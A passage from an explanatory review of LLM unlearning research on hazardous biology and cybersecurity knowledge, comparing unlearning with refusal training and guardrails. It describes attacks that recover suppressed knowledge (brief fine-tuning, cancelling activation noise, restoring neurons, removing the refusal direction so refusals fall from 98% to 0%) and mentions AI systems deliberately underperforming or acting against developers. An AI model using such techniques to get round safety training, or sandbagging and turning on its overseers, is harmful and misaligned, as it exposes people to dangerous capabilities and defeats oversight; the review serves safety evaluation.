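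This refusal training was also unusual because Łucki and colleagues trained the model to refuse on exactly the subjects and in the question format that they would later test, which they considered the fairest comparison with unlearning. A company's usual safety training covers a much wider range of requests, mostly in ordinary conversation, and might not have changed the multiple-choice score. Their DPO model is therefore a good guide to what a developer could achieve with refusals aimed at one subject, but not to the refusals that most chat models have.

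Some of the protection from refusal training was also crude. The model trained to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% on cybersecurity, about the same as the 33.7% scored by a model trained to refuse cybersecurity questions. It had evidently become worse at multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects it was never trained to refuse. An early version trained only in the chat format scored 28.7% on biology in that format but 46.8% outside it. Łucki and colleagues closed most of this gap by using the chat format for only half of the training examples.

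These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, with one refusal recipe and a limited search for good training settings. The attacks also weren't perfectly equal, since the testers adjusted the prompt search further for RMU. The ranking of the three methods is therefore provisional. These limits don't undermine the finding that the knowledge was still in the RMU model, because one successful attack is enough to show that.

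### Prompts and filters as baselines

Refusal training still requires a developer to change the weights. An even simpler approach is to leave the model alone and control what goes in and out. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, argued that researchers should compare every unlearning method with such guardrails. A guardrail can be an instruction added to each prompt, an input filter that checks the question, or an output filter that checks the answer. (Unlike data filtering, these filters work while people use the model.)

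Thaker and colleagues note that most unlearning benchmarks measure only a model's outputs. If a one-line instruction can produce the right outputs, a good score doesn't show that a method has changed the knowledge stored in the model. They tested simple guardrails on three benchmarks to see how well the guardrails would score.

One benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten the *Harry Potter* books by rating how familiar with them its answers seem. Instructing Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its familiarity score, though 20 steps of unlearning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction more closely, and GPT-4 with the instruction alone got a better familiarity score than any of the Llama models, including the unlearned ones. But the same instruction cut Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense unrelated to the books, from 57.7%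 to 18.9%.

On TOFU, an instruction had no effect, but output filters worked well. When GPT-4 checked each answer for the names of the forgotten authors, the system withheld 92% to 98% of the answers it should have withheld and still answered over 99% of the other questions correctly. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well. Thaker and colleagues treat this partly as a criticism of the benchmark, since nearly every question names exactly one author, which makes the questions easy to sort.

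WMDP was harder. Thaker and colleagues tried the instruction "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." They also built an input filter that used a small Llama model to classify whether a question would suit a general college exam. If not, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares both methods with RMU on Zephyr-7B. All scores are percentages except MT-Bench.

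| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 6.48 |

The input filter lowered the biology score by about half as much as RMU did, but it lowered the score on ordinary virology by only 4 points, compared with 26 for RMU. Thaker and colleagues also report that the filter beat RMU by ten points on chemistry, but that comparison means little because Li and colleagues had not tried to unlearn chemistry. The filter beat LLMU, an older unlearning method, on every measure, and it beat SCRUB on everything except the biology score. Those two methods would have been hard to justify over a filter that took a few sentences to write.

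A project report in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) later extended the idea by using four GPT-4 sessions for different tasks, such as deflecting or filtering. This system lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.9% to 26.3%, slightly below the 28.3% the report lists for RMU, and scored 58.4% on MMLU. The report also gives MT-Bench scores below 2 for Thaker and colleagues' guardrails, which had scored above 6 in the original experiments, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the guardrails are set up.

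Thaker and colleagues assumed a user who can only send questions to a hosted model and doesn't try to trick it. They did not test jailbreaks, and they concede that instructions may be especially easy to get around. Guardrails also offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave them out. Unlearning still has an advantage here in principle, although training an RMU model on ten examples is enough to remove most of it.

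They also ask for measurements that distinguish a model whose weights have changed from one behind a guardrail. The attacks by Łucki and colleagues do this, because anyone with the weights could bypass a guardrail without any attack. Łucki and colleagues made the same distinction when choosing which methods to test. They acknowledge that a technique called embedding-corrupted prompts outperforms RMU, but exclude it because it places a filter in front of a model whose weights stay the same, so the model itself unlearns nothing.

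### Later comparisons

Other researchers have compared unlearning with refusal training using a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests (often disguised by jailbreaks) that a model complies with. It measures how a model responds to prompts and gives little indication of what an attacker could recover by changing the weights.

By this measure unlearning has often looked better. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) found that training only on safe answers left models far more open to jailbreaks than a method called Safe Unlearning, which also trains the model against harmful answers. Its explanation is sensible. The same harmful question can be phrased in countless ways, but the harmful answers are all much alike, so it is easier to train against the answers than to recognise every version of the question. The protection extended to harmful questions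 outside the training data. The paper attributes this to the removal of harmful knowledge, but resistance to prompts can't establish that, as RMU's results under fine-tuning show. The explanation should also apply to DPO, which, unlike training only on safe answers, trains against the harmful answer.

In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), refusal training with DPO reduced the attack success rate to roughly 5–10%. Ordinary unlearning on a list of harmful examples reduced it to nearly zero on the harmful questions themselves, but did not work as well on jailbreak versions of them. The paper's own method got close to zero on both by making the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, including harmless abilities. That might suit a single-purpose medical assistant, but a general assistant would lose most of its usefulness. The paper explicitly does not claim that DPO is uniformly inferior.

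*JPU* (2026) compares three unlearning-based defences with two safety-alignment methods, one of them circuit breaking, and reports that its own unlearning method resists jailbreaks better than the others in nearly all cases. Its figures for Safe Unlearning range from under 1% to almost 16%, so how well a defence ranks can depend a good deal on which attack the testers choose. For models that handle images as well as text, *Safety Mirage* (2025) proposes using RMU and NPO to remedy weaknesses in safety fine-tuning, with unsafe questions and answers as the forget set.

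Some recent methods combine refusal training with unlearning. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO alone has limitations as safety training. It splits the task into training the model to refuse, even after it has begun a harmful answer, and lowering the probability of harmful content through unlearning. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) groups this kind of method with Safe Unlearning and gradient ascent on harmful answers as defences against jailbreaks. Developers who only need to resist jailbreak prompts have little reason to choose between refusal training and unlearning, since they can use both.

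## Recovering forgotten facts by training on other facts

Łucki and colleagues trained a model on ten examples of general biology and restored most of what RMU had hidden. Ten examples cannot teach a model much, but with more biology in the training data, the model may learn some answers afresh, and a higher score no longer shows that they were in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They revised the paper in February 2025 after finding a mistake in one of their four datasets, and the corrected result changes how much readers can rely on some other unlearning experiments.

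### The logic of the test

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. Now imagine that the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights should end up the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let θ be the weights after the original training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the right answer. Removal is complete if

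I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, so that knowing all but one of them wouldn't help someone guess the last. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they train the unlearned model on the right answers to T and measure its accuracy on V. They call this retraining on T.

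Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the capitals of fifty countries, and a tester then retrains it on forty of them. Learning that Lima is the capital of Peru does not reveal the capital of Mongolia, one of the ten countries left out. If the model can now name Ulaanbaatar, that fact must still have been in its weights after unlearning, and the retraining only undid a general tendency to get capitals wrong.

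### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
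| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with invented names | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

Deeb and Roger divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four parts (628 questions) as T and the fifth as V. They spent most of their effort keeping T and V independent. For MMLU, they assigned whole groups of subjects to either T or V, so a model might be trained on questions about electrical instruments and tested on questions about political leaders. WMDP was harder to split because some questions repeat the same fact in different words and others test a shared skill. Removing both kinds left only 785 of 3,260 questions. T and V are most clearly independent in the birthdays dataset because the years are random, but the model had to learn the birthdays before it could unlearn them.

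Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, so this method trains the model on sentences that give the year as 1971, 1973 and 1978. They applied all three methods to plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the final test, so a method could not do well just by disrupting one question format. For the main results, they only counted unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

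### What came back

RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and random incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for all three methods on all three sets of facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

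The rate was at least 88% in every case. The paper's abstract calls this 88% of "pre-unlearning accuracy", which is slightly loose, because the original model in the denominator has also trained on T. Including that training makes the comparison fairer, since practice with multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score, and that gain isn't recovered knowledge.

The recovery rate does not account for guessing, however. Suppose the original model scores 60% after the extra training and the unlearned model scores 53%. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. But a model that knew none of the answers would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. If only the points above 25% count, the unlearned model recovered 28 of 35, or 80%. The 88% figure therefore overstates the recovery a little, though most of the knowledge still came back.

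Each accuracy figure averages two runs with different choices of V, covering 314 questions in total, and has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Deeb and Roger also kept the best score from several training settings, which is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could recover but raises the scores slightly. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little. Deeb and Roger ran the same test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy too.

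Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In a blog post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger reports that no method came close to halving the accuracy that remained after retraining, even when applied strongly enough to start destroying the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked several methods at five points during unlearning, using its own measure of recovery, and similarly found that either the knowledge stayed recoverable or the model began to give irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

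*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers one explanation for why training on T also recovers V. It hypothesizes that current unlearning methods add a single inhibitor to the model, which switches on in certain contexts and blocks all the forgotten facts. Training on any of those facts would weaken the inhibitor and so bring back the others.

### The duplicate birthdays

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported that retraining also recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICLR asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with unique pairs and reran the experiments. This time, retraining could not recover most of the information after gradient difference or random incorrect answers, with recovery rates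 under 35% for both. They do not make the same claim for RMU. Roger's post, which makes its claim about all the datasets, predates the correction.

Guessing could account for nearly all of a 35% recovery rate. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on T, and measured its accuracy on V. The best result they could get was 31.2%. One of their models that had learned the birthdays scored 98%, and relative to that score, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 31.2/98, or about 32%.

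It is unclear why a few duplicates made so much difference. The birthdays may also have still been in the weights, and the test failed to detect them. High accuracy on V shows the information was there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence of its absence, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on T would uncover only the facts in T.

Deeb and Roger tried to make their test fail in roughly this way. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. They used other invented people's birthdays as the retain set, which pushed the model to hide only particular birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to about a third, but retraining on T brought accuracy on V back above 80%. The test can therefore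 detect birthdays that are only hidden, even when they are hidden selectively, so real removal is the likelier explanation in the corrected experiment, though Deeb and Roger don't call the test a guarantee.

### Why planted facts may be easier to remove

The birthdays were the only facts the model learned by fine-tuning. In pretraining data, the same fact may appear in many documents, in different words and next to related facts. The model may therefore learn several ways to reach the answer, and unlearning may block only some of them. Fine-tuning may make a shallower change that further training can easily reverse.

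Another possibility is that the birthdays were easy to remove because they were random. One invented person's birth year is unrelated to another's, so the model may store each separately, and training on some would not recover the rest. The Years dataset is evidence against this, because the exact years of different events are also largely unrelated, yet those facts returned about as readily as the facts in the other datasets. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of planted facts, so their results are inconclusive. A cleaner experiment would scatter invented facts through the pretraining text and then try to unlearn them.

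Either way, the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks built on planted facts. TOFU is the best-known example, and much of the evidence for NPO comes from TOFU's invented authors. A method may pass such a benchmark because the planted facts were easy to remove. Deeb and Roger say that these tests "may overestimate robustness", and one dataset doesn't justify a stronger claim. Even planted facts aren't always removed, since some of TOFU's came back in other experiments.

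### Related text instead of forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger's tester could train on most of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave their tester only the unlearned model and some text related to the forgotten topic, not the original model or the answers. The tester can fine-tune the model using either its public weights or a company's fine-tuning service. Hu and colleagues tried this on TOFU, *Harry Potter* and WMDP.

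In an experiment on the TOFU benchmark, gradient ascent was used to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten invented authors. The model was then trained on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the others. For one author, the training text mentioned *Promise by the Seine*. Before this training, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" as another of the author's books, and afterwards it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. The success rate was above 70% when unlearning had been brief, and fell as unlearning went on. Too much retraining also lowered it, because the model began to imitate the title in its training text and produced "Promise by the River Algiers".

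The first *Harry Potter* test worked in a similar way. Hu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on extracts from the books that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", and it could again name Hermione Granger when asked about her. In the second test, a model had memorized passages from one of the novels and then unlearned them. After training on general facts that GPT-4 wrote about the main characters, it reproduced some passages word for word and others in garbled form.

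The WMDP test is the most relevant to dangerous knowledge. Hu and colleagues chose 15 questions, found public articles on their subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, checking that none of the text directly answered a test question. They then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. In one version of the experiment, unlearning trained only a small set of added weights. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered that to between 1 and 1.67, and training on the background text raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning easier to reverse, but they also report large recoveries when unlearning changed all the weights.

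The results for RMU were more mixed. The model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% and then returned to 48.1%, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. But the rating of its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, because it mostly repeated a single token, which would have been almost useless to a user. When the testers used their knowledge of which layer RMU had altered, the rating reached 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy recovered only to 40.3%. Łucki and colleagues had also found that, after RMU, a model's multiple-choice scores could recover more than its conversational ability did.

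### Recovery or teaching

To check whether training recovers forgotten facts or teaches them anew, a tester can give the same training to a model that never learned those facts. If that model's score does not improve, the training text did not supply the answers.

Hu and colleagues ran this control for TOFU by training an ordinary copy of Phi-1.5, which had never seen the invented authors, on the same text about one book by each. It named none of their other books, however long it was trained. The unlearned model, trained on the same text, succeeded in 40% of cases at best and 20% after longer training. The test covered only ten authors, but a model cannot produce the exact title of a nonexistent book by luck. In the same control for the memorized passages, the overlap between the model's text and the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.145 before training on the character facts and 0.141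 after.

They did not run this control for WMDP. It would have been difficult because any ordinary language model already knows a good deal of biology, so the control needs a model retrained without the hazardous texts. Hu and colleagues instead varied the text they used on a model unlearned with gradient ascent.

| Training text | WMDP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7 |
| Gibberish | 25.1 |
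| Related background, in German | 43.8 |
| Related background, in English | 47.8 |

The gibberish result shows that further training alone does not bring the knowledge back, but the related text may have taught the model about the subject anew. However, general background on the subjects of 15 questions, with no direct answers in it, is unlikely to teach a model enough to gain 23 points. I(U(θ); Y) is therefore probably well above zero here, though the evidence is less conclusive than for TOFU.

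Deeb and Roger have a full control only for the birthdays dataset (the 31.2% described above). For world history, school subjects and WMDP, they rely on careful selection, so some leakage between T and V is possible. But the leakage would have to be very large, and occur in all three datasets, to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

Hu and colleagues also suggest why retraining on related text can recover forgotten facts. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each forgotten token separately, which may not break the association between one token and the next. They showed this with lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. A model memorized the lists and then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. Hu and colleagues then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The pair was easier to recover when the model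 had learned a stronger association between the two names. If the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the retrained model produced it every time, compared with 23% of cases for three appearances and none for one.

A reader of Roger's post objected that removing every trace of *Harry Potter* from a model might leave a recognisable gap, and that a little training on the books might then be enough to fill it in. The test would then indicate hidden knowledge although none was left. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can so easily turn the gap into the facts, an attacker could do the same, and perhaps so could the model. The objection has some force for a connected story, in which one detail helps predict the next. It has much less for independent facts, because a gap that reveals the year of a particular event still contains that year in some form.

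### The case for real removal

Roger concludes in his post that current unlearning is "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". He still thinks removal is worth pursuing, partly because it is easier to check. A developer who relies on resistance to jailbreaks can never be sure that nobody will find a new one, which could extract everything the model was trained not to reveal, whereas no prompt can extract facts that have been removed. The retraining test should also work on a model that deliberately underperforms, since training on T pushes it to answer as well as it can.

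His other reason is that the AI system itself might misuse what it knows. Roger works on the risk that a capable system might act against its developers, which he argues would be harder without certain knowledge. A system that knew no biology could hardly threaten people with a biological weapon. If nine in ten of the software vulnerabilities it knew about were fake, trying to exploit one would probably expose it. He would also remove facts about the company that runs the system and published descriptions of how an AI might seize power. A developer could train one model and then derive versions that each lack the knowledge their job doesn't require.

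A system might work out some of this again by reasoning, so Roger would combine removal with monitoring of the system's written reasoning. He also accepts that removal cannot stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the prompt, or from using permitted knowledge for a bad purpose. For example, a model that helps students with hacking exercises can also help criminals. As systems become more powerful, he expects them to be able to rediscover more facts and pick up more from prompts. He does not expect removal to contain a system far more intelligent than people.

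Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach might suffice. They still aim for removal because, they argue, developers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach. This is a good argument for a model whose weights are public, but a weaker one for a hosted model, where the company can watch for attacks and control who may fine-tune.

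No method in these experiments removed facts learned in pretraining. Roger suggests three approaches that might. The first is to train on false facts mixed so well with true ones that the model can't distinguish them, although the simple version tested in the paper did not work. The second is to use a better understanding of how networks store facts to reverse the process. The third is to filter the pretraining data. The paper dismisses filtering as impractical because the datasets are so large, but the post considers it a real option with two difficulties. A large model may infer the missing facts from the data that remains, and a developer has to get the filter right the first time because trials on smaller models only partly predict how well it will work on a larger one.

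## What unlearned models still hold inside

Deeb and Roger inferred that knowledge was hidden because it came back after more training, but that training could have taught the model something new. Looking inside a model without training it avoids that doubt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with public models that had unlearned cybersecurity. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

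### Ranking the answers by their text

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. By the standard measure, the models seemed to have lost their cybersecurity knowledge. Their accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

The standard measure uses only the answer letters. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. In the Canberra example, the standard measure checks whether the model favours the letter next to "Canberra", and the text-based measure checks whether it rates the word "Canberra" as likelier than "Sydney", "Melbourne" or "Perth". In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer's text still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

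How much knowledge "most" implies depends on how many answers would be right by chance. A model with no relevant knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time. Some of the original model's correct answers were also lucky guesses, especially in cybersecurity, where scores are low even before unlearning. Zephyr-7B, for example, scored 44% there before unlearning. If each answer came from either knowledge or a random guess, about 25% of its answers came from knowledge and another 19% were correct guesses, so only 58% of its correct answers reflected knowledge. A copy that kept all of this knowledge and guessed afresh on the other questions would rank the right answer first on about 68% of the questions the original got right. To reach 50%, a copy would need to keep a little under three fifths of the knowledge.

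By this rough calculation, a checkpoint that passes the halfway mark has retained much of the original model's knowledge. But real models' guesses aren't independent. If the original and unlearned models both tend to choose answers that merely sound plausible, the halfway mark is easier to pass.

The count of 14 also isn't a proportion of methods, since several checkpoints can come from one family of methods. The other nine checkpoints may not have lost the knowledge, because a method that damages a model's general handling of text could also spoil its ranking of the answers.

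Unlearning that works in one question format often fails in another. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which different questions and strategic prompts could recover specific information that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten. It distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery. Tests that vary the prompts are closer to an ordinary user's access, which is limited to prompts, than tests that require the weights. They also need a control model that never learned the material, because a prompt can give away part of the answer.

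### Noise on hazardous text

To find out why the scores fell, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron here is one unit of a multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that RMU changes. For every token, the neuron computes a single number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by it. The network adds the result to a running total that the layers pass along. If h is the running total, a₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is its output vector, a perceptron with n neurons changes the total to

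h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron whose activation rises from 0.1 to 5 therefore adds fifty times as much of the same vector.

According to Infobae, the unlearning methods that do best on the standard test make certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but leave them weak on other text. The extra activation adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer without deleting the knowledge behind it. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, in this case cybersecurity text.

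RMU should belong to this group, because its loss trains the model to produce large, meaningless activations on forget-set text and leave activations unchanged elsewhere. A mechanism that stays off during ordinary text would also explain why RMU barely lowers general scores and why so little training reverses it, since that training only has to weaken the trigger. *Layered Unlearning* speculated that a single inhibitor blocks all the forgotten facts, and neurons like these would be a concrete form of it.

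In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the recovery was partial and that the group contained a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

The noise is easy to see in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. On hazardous prompts, its activations match the original model's in the early layers, then diverge and jump in size just after the seventh layer, whose output RMU trains. Cancelling one noise direction for biology and one for cybersecurity makes the model write coherently again and recovers about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and 45% on cybersecurity, which would put the scores at roughly 54% and 35%. Like Łucki and colleagues' similar test, this requires the original model and control over the unlearned model's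 activations. These 2024 figures come from a few days of informal work with one pair of models, so they are approximate.

The repaired model was fluent but not always right. When asked for a biological fact that the original model had readily stated, it replied that no such thing was known. This suggests that RMU has a shallow effect, which is to add noise, and a deeper one that actually removes something. For instance, RMU may turn neurons that used to help with biology into sources of noise, so that cancelling the noise would not restore their old contribution.

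But Łucki and colleagues' version of the test restored the same model's full biology score, so most of what the simpler version failed to recover must still have been in the model. A partial recovery therefore shows only the minimum that a model retains.

### Answers suppressed near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR lower the score in another way. (SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.) Infobae reports that these models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it at the end. The damage also extends to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

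The losses help explain the difference for at least two of these methods. Gradient ascent and NPO penalize only the model's predictions, so a change near the output is enough to reduce their losses, whereas RMU has to disrupt the activations partway through the network.

Łucki and colleagues' results on biology loosely fit this account. Reading answers from the intermediate layers recovered more from their NPO model than from their RMU model, which is expected if NPO suppresses answers in the late layers. But the NPO model's score on this test was still far below the original model's score, so either NPO also weakened the answers in the middle layers or the test missed some of them.

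Suppression near the output looks very similar to the goal of refusal training, since the model works out an answer and then doesn't give it. Suppression may be the worse option for a developer, because refusals aren't supposed to affect ordinary text.

### Is it refusal under another name?

Unlearning may leave a model's knowledge in place and only teach the model to refuse. In many chat models, refusal depends on one direction in the activations, and removing that direction makes the model comply with almost every request. If an unlearned model were only refusing, removing the direction should also recover the knowledge.

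Tests on six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with biology unlearned by a different method, count against the idea that unlearned models score low because they refuse to answer. Only one version allowed a clean test. It was unlearned with RMU combined with ILU, a form of training meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Cancelling the refusal direction cut this model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't rise, and the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In the other five, either the tests found no clean refusal direction or the model was already too damaged to test.

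Unlearning weakened refusals in some of these models. The clearest case is IDK-AP, a method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions while preserving its other answers. The original model refused 98% of harmful requests in a standard set, but the IDK-AP version complied with most of them. A developer who wants both unlearning and refusals would have to retest the refusals after unlearning.

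Two other tests on the same six models did raise the biology score. One cancelled the main difference between the unlearned and the original model's activations on forget-set text. The other fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 73.2%.

| Method | After unlearning | After cancelling the difference | After training on mathematics |
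|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed recovery | 44.3 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | No confirmed recovery | 54.1 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 |

Training the RMU model on school mathematics, which contains no virology, restored 92% of the accuracy it had lost. This is clearer evidence that the model had kept the knowledge than Łucki and colleagues' test with general biology, because mathematics is much further from the questions.

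The other rows should be interpreted more cautiously. The gradient difference model scored 24.9% on MMLU before the mathematics training and 54.7% after it. It had been guessing on every subject, so its low biology score was not evidence that it had lost biology knowledge in particular. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so a user could not get the knowledge behind its 56.4% score by talking to it.

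Even the RMU scores overstate how much knowledge was recovered. In a small sample of questions that the two RMU models got right only after the difference was cancelled, 40% to 47% of the written answers gave reasoning that supported the choice. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or failed to support it. But on questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the figure was only 60% to 63%, so much of the incoherence came from general damage done by unlearning and doesn't show that the recovered answers were flukes. Like the earlier work on Zephyr-7B, this was an informal project, and nobody has repeated it on larger models.

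### What recovery can prove

Like retraining, these tests can only show that a recovered answer was still in the weights if they did not supply the answer themselves.

Ranking answers by their text meets this condition best. It changes nothing in the model and gives it nothing to learn from, so only surface cues such as an answer's length could inflate the result. Cancelling a direction meets it nearly as well. The tester needs the original model to find the direction, but cancelling it only removes something from the activations. Because it removes the same thing for every question, it could hardly supply the right answers to hundreds of different four-choice questions.

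Restoring neurons gives less clear-cut evidence, because it copies weights from a model that has the knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about 460,000 perceptron neurons, each with 12,288 weights. Fifty neurons would hold over 600,000 weights, while an answer key for all 1,987 questions takes up fewer than 4,000 bits, so the restored neurons could in principle bring the answers with them. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because unlearning probably left most of those nearly unchanged, and restoring them would do little either way.

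Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to hold hundreds of facts, which is a better reason to doubt that the answers are stored in the restored neurons. Switching the altered neurons off would be a stricter test than restoring them, because it adds nothing from the original model.

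Together, these results are good evidence that many of these models still contain hazardous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the models are dangerous. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it unprompted. Infobae points out that Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the models could help anyone with a cyberattack, and the biology experiments did not measure practical help either. The 23 checkpoints were public research models, not Anthropic's commercial systems. Inc. Russia adds that the results apply to particular models and methods and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

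Several of these tests also require the original model, and anyone who has it has no reason to recover anything from the unlearned version. These tests are more useful for diagnosis than as attacks. The fine-tuning results are the relevant evidence for an attacker who has only the unlearned weights.

### Why a good score may favour hiding

Shone and Dunlap suggest, in Infobae's account, that a method that erased dangerous information might do badly on today's tests. This could happen because Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of the forget set. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Australian geography, supplies texts about thirty towns, and then tests it on fifty others. A method that erased only what those texts had taught would leave the model's knowledge of the other fifty towns intact, so it would fail the test. To pass, the model has to detect Australian geography as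 a topic and break down whenever it comes up. A trigger like the one in the cybersecurity models would do this.

Erasure is even harder because hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap. Removing the hazardous knowledge would probably damage the ordinary knowledge too, and the model would score lower on tests of what it should keep. A method that adds noise only on hazardous text avoids that penalty.

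Shone and Dunlap therefore doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from its forget set. They propose keeping dangerous knowledge separate during training.

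## Retraining without the data as the standard of comparison

Hu and colleagues could not tell how much of their unlearned model's 23-point gain on WMDP was recovered knowledge, because they had no model trained without the hazardous texts for comparison. Unlearning researchers have long defined success as matching such a model, but few studies of dangerous knowledge include one.

### What an unlearned model should match

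Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. The original model is then A(D), and the retrained model is A(D \ F), where D \ F means everything in D except F. An unlearning method U starts from the original model and tries to produce something that nobody could tell apart from the retrained one:

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D \ F)

This can't mean identical weights, because training involves chance. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that two models trained on the same data may respond quite differently to the same prompt. The formal definition therefore compares how likely each procedure is to produce any given model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

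P[U(A(D), F) is in S] = P[A(D \ F) is in S]

Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. The usual condition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much a result can reveal about one person's data:

P[U(A(D), F) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D \ F) is in S] + δ

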